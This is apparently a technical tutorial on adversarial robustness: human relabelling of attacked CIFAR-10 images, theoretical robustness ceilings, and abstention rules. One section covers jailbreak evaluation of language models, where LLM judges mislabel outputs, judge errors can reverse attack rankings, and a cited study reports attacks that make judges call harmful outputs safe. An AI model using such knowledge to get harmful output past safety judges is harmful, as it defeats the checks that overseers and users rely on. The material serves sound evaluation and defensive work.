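Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether an attack limit of 8/255 is small enough to preserve the true class of CIFAR-10 images. Their best network classified 93.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified.

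Assuming people would have been right about all 7,371 images the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This means they were right on only about 64% of the 2,629 images they saw. They scored about 25% higher on the unaltered versions of the same photographs.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, and the images clearly showed the wrong class when inspected. The others showed no clear object. Both failures described at the start of this section therefore occur at the usual radius.

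Some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. If people scored 25% higher on the unaltered versions, they still got between 11% and 15% of them wrong, and the attack can't have caused those errors. The raters also knew the purpose of the study, and three people are too few to show how a typical person would do. The 90.46% could be too high, since the researchers didn't test people on the other 7,371 images. It also isn't an estimate of how people would do on changes designed to fool them instead of the network.

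Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction has the same flaw as rechecking only a model's errors, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. An attack may also have changed the class of some images on which the network kept its answer, and those would be errors counted as successes. On about 284 of the removed images, most people gave the same answer as the network. If the true class is what people see, the network was right about these images, and they could be counted as correct instead of removed.

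The same paper predicts how high robust accuracy could go with more training. The researchers varied the network size and the amount and quality of artificial training images, then fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 100 million times as many as all the paper's experiments used. The agreement between the two figures hints at a limit, but the predicted figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and the estimate for people depends on an untested assumption. "Calculating how much robustness is possible" covers attempts to derive such a limit directly.

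### Small changes that alter human judgements

Bartoldson and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which attacks on networks fooled people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked networks with no special training against attacks, and the resulting images fooled people only when they had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used networks trained to resist attacks. Their altered photographs fooled people more easily, and people sometimes couldn't identify the original class even with extra time.

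A validity check should give people unlimited time to look. If their first answer is wrong but they answer correctly after looking longer, the true class hasn't changed and they made an ordinary mistake. If they can't recover the original class however long they look, the original label is no longer a fair standard for a classifier.

The results also suggest that a fixed radius can become less suitable as networks improve. An attack on a weak network can succeed with changes that look meaningless to people, but an attack on a network that relies on the same features as people is more likely to change those features. The standard test then counts more correct answers as failures.

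Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes two photographs attacked at 8/255. A network changed its answer from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. When Fort showed both attacked photographs to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, most people agreed with the network's new answers. This evidence is anecdotal, and Fort helped invent the defence under attack, but the result is consistent with the larger study.

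Fort's main finding is a simpler error by another team, which had reported that an attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. The team's program applied the attack in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured each change from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The team acknowledged the mistake. With the total change limited to 8/255, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

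### The current leaders, and recent validity checks

In April 2026, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack had put the runner-up ahead at 75.28%, but a more suitable attack caused further failures and lowered that to 73.10%. The best figure on CIFAR-100 was 42.66%.

The list had no entries from after 2024. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, counts 98 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 models on the list, dated from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the same network first. The list would look the same if researchers had stopped submitting new models, so it is weak evidence that robustness has stopped improving.

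The gap between the top two networks is 61 images in 10,000, but human raters considered 727 of the leader's attacked images invalid. Attacks on the runner-up would produce different invalid images, and nobody has published a count. The ranking could therefore change if people relabelled the attacked images for both networks.

Some recent benchmarks in other fields include a validity check. *INFACT* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about altered videos, had three people review 200 examples of each kind of alteration without knowing its details. The original answer remained correct in at least 99.5% of examples for most kinds of alteration, and in 94.5% when the alteration was a misleading caption. Even a result of 99.5%, or one failure in 200, is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

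*EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. Three experts reviewed 500 solutions that the researchers had altered in ways meant to keep them correct. For one kind of change, which made solutions longer, 3.6% were invalid. Before scoring, the researchers removed the altered solutions that they considered invalid from the full set, leaving 4,687 of 5,000. Reporting the number removed lets readers judge how much removing them could have affected the scores.

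Some human studies of attacked inputs don't check whether the class has changed. In *SCOOTER* (2025), people rated how likely it was that an image had been modified. These ratings don't establish the class, because an image can look modified and still clearly show a dog, or look natural and show a cat where there used to be a dog. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, and notes that researchers have not yet applied the established methods for measuring human perception to such images.

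### When another model supplies the label

Attacks on language models raise a similar problem, except that the output's label is in doubt. A tester sends altered requests to a model that should refuse them, and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce harmful output. Having people read thousands of outputs is expensive, so another language model, called a judge, usually labels which ones are harmful.

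Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge's verdict from the criterion it stands in for, such as whether an expert would find that an output breaks a company's policy. The published success rate counts verdicts, but readers want to know how often outputs meet the criterion. The researchers argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. If one attack succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%, the first may still be no more effective. The tests may have used different requests or counted success differently, or the judge may have made different errors on the two sets of outputs.

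*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on outputs from four language models under several attacks. People rated 6,642 outputs on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. They then tested four judges on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. The paper reports an average accuracy of 57% in one passage and 53% in another, where guessing would score 50%.

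The result shows that the judges were poor at telling real successes from false alarms, the distinction that matters most for a success rate. It doesn't show that judges are right about only half of all outputs. To save money, the researchers asked people to label only outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge that flagged every remaining output would score exactly 50% on the balanced selection.

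The paper is inconsistent about how common false alarms were. It gives 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs, but reports these as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. If the counts are right, only 22% of the outputs the fifth judge flagged were harmful. The paper also reports that outputs with higher harm ratings were rarer, which fits the counts better than the percentages.

Asking several judges does not reliably solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. Among the judges whose results the paper reports clearly, each was right less than a third of the time when all the others had mislabelled an output. The paper also cites earlier work on what misleads judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Li and colleagues (2025) found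 that some deliberate attacks could make judges label every harmful output safe.

### How judge errors can reverse a comparison

Suppose we test two attacks, A and B, with 1,000 outputs each. The judge correctly flags 90% of harmful outputs for both. It also flags 20% of A's harmless outputs but only 4% of B's, because A tends to produce garbled text, which the judge is more likely to flag.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
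|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful outputs | 100 | 150 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90 | 135 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 180 | 34 |
| Reported success rate | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| True success rate | 10% | 15% |

Attack A appears much more successful, although B produces 50% more harmful outputs than A. As with labels that favour one model, a larger test would not correct this. A defence can also appear more effective than it is. If it made A's outputs less garbled but no less harmful, A's reported success rate would fall.

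People can estimate the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, by checking a random sample of the flagged outputs. For attack A, the precision is 90/270, or one third. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported success rate by the precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. For attack A, the correction gives 9%, which is slightly low because it leaves out the 10 harmful outputs that the judge missed.

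Correcting for both kinds of error requires a sample of unflagged outputs as well:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For A, this is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. The formula is the earlier one for wrong labels, with separate error rates for the two classes. The result is sensitive to those rates, and if A's false-alarm rate were 25% instead of 20%, the same reported rate would correspond to a true rate of about 3%. The evaluator also has to measure the error rates separately for each attack and each model, because using the same rates for A and B would keep the wrong ranking.

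False alarms do more damage when a test counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of several outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 such outputs. Comparing an attack that gets 50 attempts with one that gets a single attempt is therefore misleading, even with the same judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

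### What to ask of a robustness claim

Before relying on a published robustness figure, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

- What could the attacker change, by how much, and under which measure of distance? Someone should have measured the finished inputs against the originals, since a program can exceed its own limit by accident.
- Does the figure come from attacks or from a proof? Attacks may have missed failures. A proof can rule them out, but usually only for keeping the original label.
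- Did people classify the attacked inputs without seeing the original or its label? They need unlimited time and the option to answer "none of these". They should also classify unaltered inputs, so that the attack doesn't get the blame for pictures that were already unclear.
- Did the check include inputs on which the classifier passed as well as those on which it failed? A random sample of 400 attacked inputs would estimate an invalid share of about 7% to within 2 or 3 percentage points.
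- What is the score with the original labels, and what is it after relabelling? The report should say how many inputs the researchers removed and how they treated those that had clearly become another class.
- If the claim is that one classifier beats another, is the gap larger than the effect that invalid inputs could have on it? Each classifier needs its own check, because attacks on different classifiers produce different images.
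- If a model judged the outputs, how often did it miss harmful ones and raise false alarms for each attack and each tested model? Both sides of a comparison should also have had the same requests, number of attempts and definition of success.

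## Calculating how much robustness is possible

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from trained networks to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Researchers can also calculate a ceiling from the data alone. If an attacker can make two inputs of different classes identical, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

### The ceiling for the sorting machine

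Suppose an attacker can shift each sensor reading by one step before it reaches the machine. This doesn't change the items' true classes. Clear orange and clear blue can each become grey, and grey can become either of them.

The attacker can turn every reading grey. The machine then has no evidence about any item, and the best it can do is call everything orange, which is right for 520 items in 1,000. No rule can therefore have a robust accuracy above 52%, even if it answers partly at random. With three readings and two answers there are only eight fixed rules, so we can also check them one by one. These are the four sensible ones:

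| Clear orange | Grey | Clear blue | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | orange | orange | 52% | 52% |
| blue | blue | blue | 48% | 48% |
| orange | orange | blue | 91.2% | 39.6% |
| orange | blue | blue | 87.2% | 39.6% |

The other four rules give both answers but misclassify at least one clear reading, and none has a robust accuracy above 0.4%. The attacker can make the rule with the best clean accuracy wrong about everything except the 396 orange items with a clear orange reading. The most robust rule ignores its input, so a robust accuracy of 52% is no evidence of a useful machine unless the clean accuracy is well above the share of the most common class.

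The highest possible robust accuracy depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker could only swap grey and clear blue readings, the most robust rule would call both blue, and its clean and robust accuracy would both be 87.2%. The usual rule would still have 91.2% clean accuracy, but only 39.6% robust accuracy. The owner would have to give up 4 points of clean accuracy to gain almost 48 points of robust accuracy, however well the classifier was trained.

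### Why the most accurate rule can be fragile

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show where this conflict comes from when a classifier has many measurements. They calculate the ceiling exactly for two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same shape. If the measurements are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each one by up to β, then

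lowest robust error = Q( √( Σᵢ max(μᵢ − β, 0)² ) )

Here μᵢ is half the distance between the two classes' averages on measurement i, and Q(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds z. An attacker can erase the difference between the classes' averages on any measurement where μᵢ is at most β.

For example, take one strong measurement with μ = 2 and 100 weak ones with μ = 0.3, and let the attacker change each by 0.3:

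| Rule | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of all 101 measurements | 0.016% | 17% |
| Strong measurement only | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The weak measurements are real evidence, and together they make the first rule almost perfect. But the attacker can shift all 100 at once, and the first rule then does much worse than the one that ignores them. The 4.5% is the lowest error any rule could have under this attack.

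### Counting conflicts in a real dataset

With photographs, we can look for conflicts in a sample. Two images conflict if they are at most twice the perturbation radius apart, because the attacker can then move both to the point halfway between them.

Counting conflicting pairs would overstate the damage. If one blue item conflicts with ten orange ones, there are ten conflicts, but a classifier can avoid them all by giving up on the blue item. The method of Bhagoji and colleagues instead has three steps:

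1. Take k images from each of two classes and measure the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other.
2. Mark the pairs that conflict.
3. Find the largest number of conflicting pairs, m, such that no image belongs to more than one of them.

Every classifier must be wrong about at least one image in each of these m pairs, so the robust error on the sample is at least m/(2k). This bound is exact because, by a theorem about matchings, removing some set of m images always eliminates every conflict, and some classifier is robust on all the rest. On the conveyor belt, every orange item conflicts with every blue one, so m is 480 and the best robust accuracy is again 52%. Dohmatob derived a similar matching calculation in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020).

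Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found almost no conflicts when the attacker may change each pixel by a limited amount, as in the usual test. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lowest possible error stayed almost zero until the radius reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so the lowest possible error rises to 50%. For CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error rose above zero only after a radius of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

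They also limited the total change to an image to a fixed radius, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At some radii this gave accuracy ceilings below 100%, but the networks they trained to resist attacks fell short of the ceiling, and the gap grew with the radius. On CIFAR-10, training failed beyond a radius of 1.5, although the ceiling fell to the level of guessing only at a much larger radius. In these experiments, the conflicts between images explain only part of the networks' errors.

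With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to bring three or more images of different classes to the same point, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* that the calculation can safely leave out combinations that involve many classes. This made the calculation practical on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

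### How far apart the classes are

If the closest two images of different classes are more than twice the radius apart, there are no conflicts at all. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance in four image datasets, as the largest difference in any one colour value:

| Dataset | Usual radius | Distance needed | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training pair |
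|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed 3 of the 73,257 training images, which were a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image.

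Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose that any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, and give each input the class of its nearest possible member. An attack of size r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. They conclude that robustness and accuracy are not inherently in conflict on such data, and attribute the shortfall in practice to current training methods. In their experiments, networks trained to resist attacks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap.

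Some other kinds of data are less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) calculates how many examples one would have to remove from each of 13 datasets to separate the classes by a tiny distance. Eight datasets needed no removals, but the two worst needed 21% and 32%. Most of the conflicts occurred in datasets whose measurements had been reduced to yes or no, which can make different cases identical, as the three-word sensor does. In the worst dataset, no classifier could be robustly right about more than 68% of the examples, even against an almost imperceptible attack.

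### Do separated samples mean separated classes?

A large gap between sampled images is weak evidence of a gap between the classes they come from. If 50,000 pictures the size of CIFAR-10's had random colour values between 0 and 1, and a coin toss labelled each one "cat" or "dog", no classifier could be right about more than half of new pictures. But two random pictures nearly always differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 values, so even the closest cat and dog would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, over four times the distance in CIFAR-10.

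The matching method would therefore find no conflicts in these pictures at a radius of 0.4, and the measurements in the table above would look excellent. The perfect classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues wouldn't help, because constructing it requires knowing every possible member of each class, not only the sampled ones. They acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but argue that close images of different classes must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. That doesn't follow, because the classes of random pictures overlap completely and still no close pair would appear in a test set.

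Ordinary networks classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which would be impossible if the classes overlapped much. This accuracy is better evidence of separation than the distances are, but it is measured on unattacked images and is weak evidence of how much each image can change before its class becomes ambiguous.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that a classifier can learn the classes from examples. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to an example from another class than to any other example from its own. The nearest-neighbour method would then misclassify it.

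At a radius of 0.3, images of different digits conflict unless they are more than 0.6 apart. Every such pair in the MNIST training set is far enough apart, but Tramèr and colleagues still turned more than a fifth of their digits into other digits within that radius. The altered images were not in the dataset, so measuring the dataset could not have revealed them. Whether they belong in the calculation depends on whether the classifier is supposed to handle them.

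*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the lowest possible error for the true distribution may be above zero even if the sample contains no conflicts. To allow for images missing from the sample, it also replaces each image with a bell-shaped cloud of similar images and calculates a bound for the clouds. This gives a more cautious ceiling, but the result depends on the width of the clouds, since narrow clouds give the original answer and wide ones can produce almost any amount of overlap.

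### Blurring the distribution

Zhang and Sun similarly estimate a ceiling on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees the correct answer under every allowed change. They reason that requiring robustness extends each input's label to all its neighbours. Across all inputs, this blurs the distribution as if each input had moved to a random point within the perturbation radius. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error.

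This gives a valid ceiling because a classifier that is right under every allowed change is also right under a random one. Its robust error therefore can't be lower than the Bayes error of the blurred distribution. If each reading on the conveyor belt moves at random to one of the readings within a step, including itself, the Bayes error rises from 8.8% to 29.7%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 70.3%. The true ceiling is 52%, because a deliberate attacker does more harm than random changes.

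Zhang and Sun measured how much blurring with a radius of 0.15 raises the Bayes error on two artificial problems in which each example has two measurements. On Moons, a pair of interlocking crescents, the error rose only from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%, because the classes alternate over short distances and blurring mixes them more.

Zhang and Sun use two definitions of robustness to get a tighter ceiling than blurring alone provides. The strict one requires the classifier to give the correct label to everything that can occur within the radius. Their Theorem 3 shows that no classifier can meet this requirement at an input whose class is even slightly uncertain. For example, 99% of items with a clear orange reading are orange, but the classifier must also correctly label the other 1%, which have the same reading. All 1,000 items on the belt have uncertain readings,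 so the ceiling under this definition is 0%.

This would be true even without an attacker, when the usual rule classifies 91.2% of items correctly. An evaluator can therefore learn little about resistance to attacks from the strict definition if the classes overlap at all. In the experiments, a classifier for Moons had a certified robust accuracy of 84.24% under the usual definition and practically zero under the strict one.

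The weaker definition is that of the standard test, which keeps the original label even if a neighbour has another true class. Zhang and Sun calculate the lowest possible error under this definition in three steps:

1. Blur the distribution and find the best rule for it.
2. Count as lost every blurred input from which an attacker could reach a point where that rule gives a different answer.
3. Add the rule's ordinary errors on the remaining blurred inputs.

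For Moons, this gives a ceiling of 85.72%, just above the 84.24% that the trained classifier reached. But the calculation doesn't always give a true ceiling. On the blurred belt, the best rule still calls clear orange and grey readings orange and clear blue readings blue. About 733 of the 1,000 blurred readings are grey or clear blue, and an attacker can change the rule's answer for all of them. The rule also misclassifies 29 of the clear orange readings. The calculation therefore gives a ceiling of 23.8%, but a rule that calls everything orange scores 52%.

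Zhang and Sun assume that all neighbourhoods have the same size, which isn't true at the ends of a three-step scale. Adding an extra reading at each end fixes that and raises the result to 43.6%. This is still too low because the calculation scores only one rule, the best one for the blurred distribution. Another rule may switch between its answers where fewer items are affected, or not switch at all.

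### The 67.49% estimate for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. They compare it with the best certified results, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and suggest that label uncertainty may explain the slow progress. The comparison is a weak test of the estimate, since results below 67.49% are also compatible with a ceiling of 80% or 100%. Certified accuracy can also lag because proofs fail for some images on which the classifier is robust.

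The estimate depends on a model of how the photographs are distributed. Zhang and Sun use a kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, determines how much the classes overlap, but Zhang and Sun don't report the bandwidth they used. At a radius of 2/255, images conflict only if they are within about 0.016 of each other, and the closest two training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. The ceiling based on the images alone is therefore 100%, and the whole loss of 32.5 points must come from the bumps or from the way the formula counts errors.

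Attacks on other networks also gave results that conflict with the estimate. The CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack at 8/255. An image that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands every change up to 2/255, so the network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255. For the true figure at 8/255 to be below the 67.49% ceiling, the attacks would have to have missed failures on more than 6% of all test images. The ceiling is supposed to apply to every classifier, certified or not, so it is probably too low.

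Zhang and Sun respond to the separation argument by saying that photographs lose information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. They cite the human labels in CIFAR-10H, where people disagreed about more than a third of the images. But each image had about 51 votes, so if people clicked the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images would have at least one stray vote. We can therefore conclude from the disagreement that some photographs may be uncertain, but not that a third of them are.

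Zhang and Sun's second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), relaxes the requirement that the answer never change. An input passes if the classifier labels it correctly and at most a chosen share of random changes within the radius alters that label. They find that the best rule gives each input the class it gives most often to nearby inputs, and that the ceiling rises as the tolerated share grows. They report that earlier work lost about 5% in accuracy to achieve this kind of robustness when up to 10% of changes could alter the label, compared with 35% for certified training.

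The relaxed requirement suits a sensor with random faults. It offers much less protection against a deliberate attacker, who will look for the 10% of changes that work. It still offers some, because Zhang and Sun prove that, under the best rule, an input that passes the relaxed test also withstands every change within some smaller radius.

### Chains of inputs that people cannot tell apart

All these ceilings depend on a numerical measure of distance, which may not match what people notice. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* instead starts from pairs of inputs that a person can't tell apart, which it calls Doppelgängers. A classifier that labels the two inputs differently makes a distinction that the person can't see.

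A row of 1,000 colour patches can change so gradually from orange to blue that nobody can tell any patch from the next. If a classifier labels the first patch orange and the last one blue, the label has to change somewhere along the row. The patches on either side of that change look identical to people but get different labels. Moving the boundary only changes which pair this happens to. Every classifier that uses both labels on the row therefore separates at least one pair of Doppelgängers.

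The argument works because "looks the same as" isn't transitive. Each patch looks the same as the next, but patch 1 looks different from patch 1,000. Kamberov's own example uses Weber's law, according to which people notice a change in a stimulus only if it reaches a fixed percentage. If people notice differences in weight of 2% or more, a chain of 36 unnoticeable steps leads from 100 grams to 200. Any classifier that divides that range into "light" and "heavy" must separate two weights that feel the same.

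If no such chain connects two groups of inputs, a classifier can separate them without splitting any pair of Doppelgängers. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if there are at least as many unconnected groups as classes. This condition almost certainly fails for the set of all possible digital photographs, because a photograph of a cat can fade into one of a truck in 255 steps that each change every colour value by at most 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and people are unlikely to see any single step. Among the photographs a classifier will actually receive, the chain may have gaps, as the distances measured by Yang and colleagues suggest.

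The result proves that such a pair exists but not that it matters. If the factory's items are all bright orange or bright blue, the machine can put its boundary among shades that never arrive. Splitting a pair may not be an error either. If the factory defines orange by a wavelength, two patches that look identical can belong to different classes, and a good instrument should separate them. If orange means whatever people would call orange, the argument shows that the definition doesn't set a sharp boundary. In that case, it is better to accept either label near the middle than to keep training.

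For well-defined problems, Kamberov also shows that accuracy and this kind of robustness can improve together. Suppose every input's Doppelgängers make up at least 1% of its class, and a classifier is right about more than 99% of each class. It can't be wrong about all the Doppelgängers of any input, so each of its errors looks identical to something it classified correctly. Removing errors is then the only way to remove the inconsistencies. For photographs, the images that look identical to a given one probably make up a tiny fraction of its class, so the accuracy required would be very close to 100%.

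### Uncertain and wrong labels as sources of vulnerability

Label problems can make a trained classifier vulnerable even if the data allow a robust one. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) found that the inputs strong image classifiers get wrong tend to have much more uncertain labels than randomly chosen inputs.

Zhang and Evans used this to improve an older way of calculating ceilings. If a classifier is wrong on some region of inputs, an attacker can cause an error on any input within the perturbation radius of that region. The older method finds the error region of a given size that is hardest to reach, but it doesn't use the labels, so the region may be one where no sensible classifier would make mistakes. Zhang and Evans consider only regions where the labels are about as uncertain as they are for inputs that real models get wrong.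 This makes the ceiling more realistic, but it then applies only to classifiers that err in the way current ones do, and a future classifier might make its errors elsewhere.

Wrong labels cause a different problem if a model memorises them. Suppose the sensor sends a number instead of a word, and 400 training items have readings spread evenly between 0 and 40, a range where nearly everything is orange. A clerk has wrongly labelled 20 of them "blue". A model that reproduces every training label will answer "blue" at those 20 readings and "orange" everywhere else. New items almost never have exactly those readings, so the model's clean accuracy hardly drops. But an attacker who can shift a reading by up to 1 can reach a wrongly labelled point from about 63% of the range. With ten times as many training items and the same 5% of wrong labels, the attacker can reach one from nearly all of the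 range.

More data therefore makes this machine less robust, although it usually helps. The maximum possible robustness hasn't changed, because a machine that answered "orange" throughout the range would be immune. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) identified this mechanism through theory and experiments in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* They found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks trained to resist attacks failed to fit some of them. They also found that removing wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust.

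*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a general version that applies to any data distribution. Random label errors are almost as harmful as the same number placed by an attacker. The errors that real annotators make are typically less harmful than random ones, probably because they cluster on ambiguous inputs, so fewer clear inputs have a wrong label nearby.

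It is less clear how much the mechanism explains failures on photographs. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from any training image with a different recorded label, including the mislabelled ones. That is seven times the usual radius, so a memorised wrong label can help an attacker only if it changes the network's answers well beyond the mislabelled image itself. Paleka and Sanyal argue that a learning method's built-in preferences can amplify the effect of wrong labels in this way. An evaluator can test for this by correcting the training labels, retraining the network and attacking it again. If robust accuracy rises, at least that part of the vulnerability was avoidable.

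## Deciding what to do with inputs the classifier cannot tell apart

Some inputs will still be indistinguishable after all the tests, and the system must still handle them. The right response depends on how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone can get more evidence.

### Four responses to a grey item

The sorting machine has four options for its 200 grey items:

| Response to grey items | Items the machine decides | Its errors | Extra work |
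|---|---|---|---|
| Guess by the odds (orange) | 1,000 | 88 | none |
| Abstain | 800 | 8 | someone sorts 200 items |
| Avoid the costlier mistake (blue) | 1,000 | 128 | none |
| Measure again | 1,000 | 28 | 200 more readings |

If the classifier abstains on the inputs it cannot tell apart, its error rate on the other 800 items is 1%. Comparing this with the original 8.8% would be misleading, because the 8.8% includes the hard items. Abstaining helps only if the people who take over have information the classifier lacks, and the tests in "Telling avoidable confusions from unavoidable ones" can show whether they do.

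Choosing by cost can be right even when it increases the number of errors. Suppose a blue item in the orange bin costs $3 and an orange item in the blue bin costs $1. Calling grey items orange produces 84 of the $3 mistakes and 4 of the $1 mistakes, for a total of $256. Calling them blue produces 4 of the $3 mistakes and 124 of the $1 mistakes, for a total of $136. Blue is the better answer whenever a blue item in the orange bin costs more than 1.5 times as much as an orange item in the blue bin, because a grey item is 1.5 times as likely to be orange as blue.

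The second sensor in the last row correctly classifies 90% of the items that read grey, whatever their true colour and independently of the first reading. It gets 20 of the 200 wrong, and the clear readings add 8 more errors. The 200 extra readings prevent 60 of the errors that guessing would make, so the sensor is better than guessing if a reading costs less than 0.3 times as much as an error. This depends on the sensors being independent, because a second copy of the first sensor might read grey again for the same reason and add no information.

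### When abstaining is worth it

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for abstaining. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the classifier should

abstain when 1 − maxₖ P(k | x) > c

The left side is the chance that the most likely class is wrong, which is also the expected loss from deciding. It is 0.4 for a grey item and 0.01 for a clear one. If c is between 0.01 and 0.4, the machine should abstain only on the grey items. If c is above 0.4, it should classify every item, and if c is below 0.01, it should abstain on all of them. With c = 0.1, abstaining on grey items gives a total loss equivalent to 28 errors (8 real errors plus 200 × 0.1), compared with 88 for guessing. With c = 0.5, the total for abstaining rises to 108.

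For two classes, the rule is two thresholds on the class probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on. With c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether an item is 88% or 96% likely to be orange, since both are above the 80% threshold.

Chow also found that one can calculate the error rate from the abstention rates alone, without any labels. In the conveyor belt example, when c rises past 0.01, the machine starts deciding 80% of the items, each with a 1% chance of error. When c passes 0.4, it starts deciding the other 20%, each with a 40% chance of error. The error rate is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 8.8%.

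### What wrong probabilities do to the rule

The rule and the calculation both depend on correct class probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that Chow's rule is optimal only if these probabilities are known exactly, and that knowing them exactly is impossible in practice.

A distribution shift can make the machine's probability estimates badly wrong. Suppose abstaining counts as 0.45 of an error, so the machine calls grey items orange instead of abstaining. When oranges fall to 20% of the stream, as in "Checking whether test results still hold on deployment data", the machine still gives grey items a 60% probability of being orange, although the true figure is now 26%. It therefore still doesn't abstain, and Chow's label-free calculation gives an overall error rate of 8.0% when the true rate is 14.2%.

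*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can fully correct for the shift in this example. Before the shift, the machine calls an item blue if its probability of being orange is below 45%, and orange if it is above 55%. Changing those thresholds to 78% and 84% gives the same decisions as correcting the probabilities for the new class frequencies. But choosing the new thresholds requires knowing about the shift.

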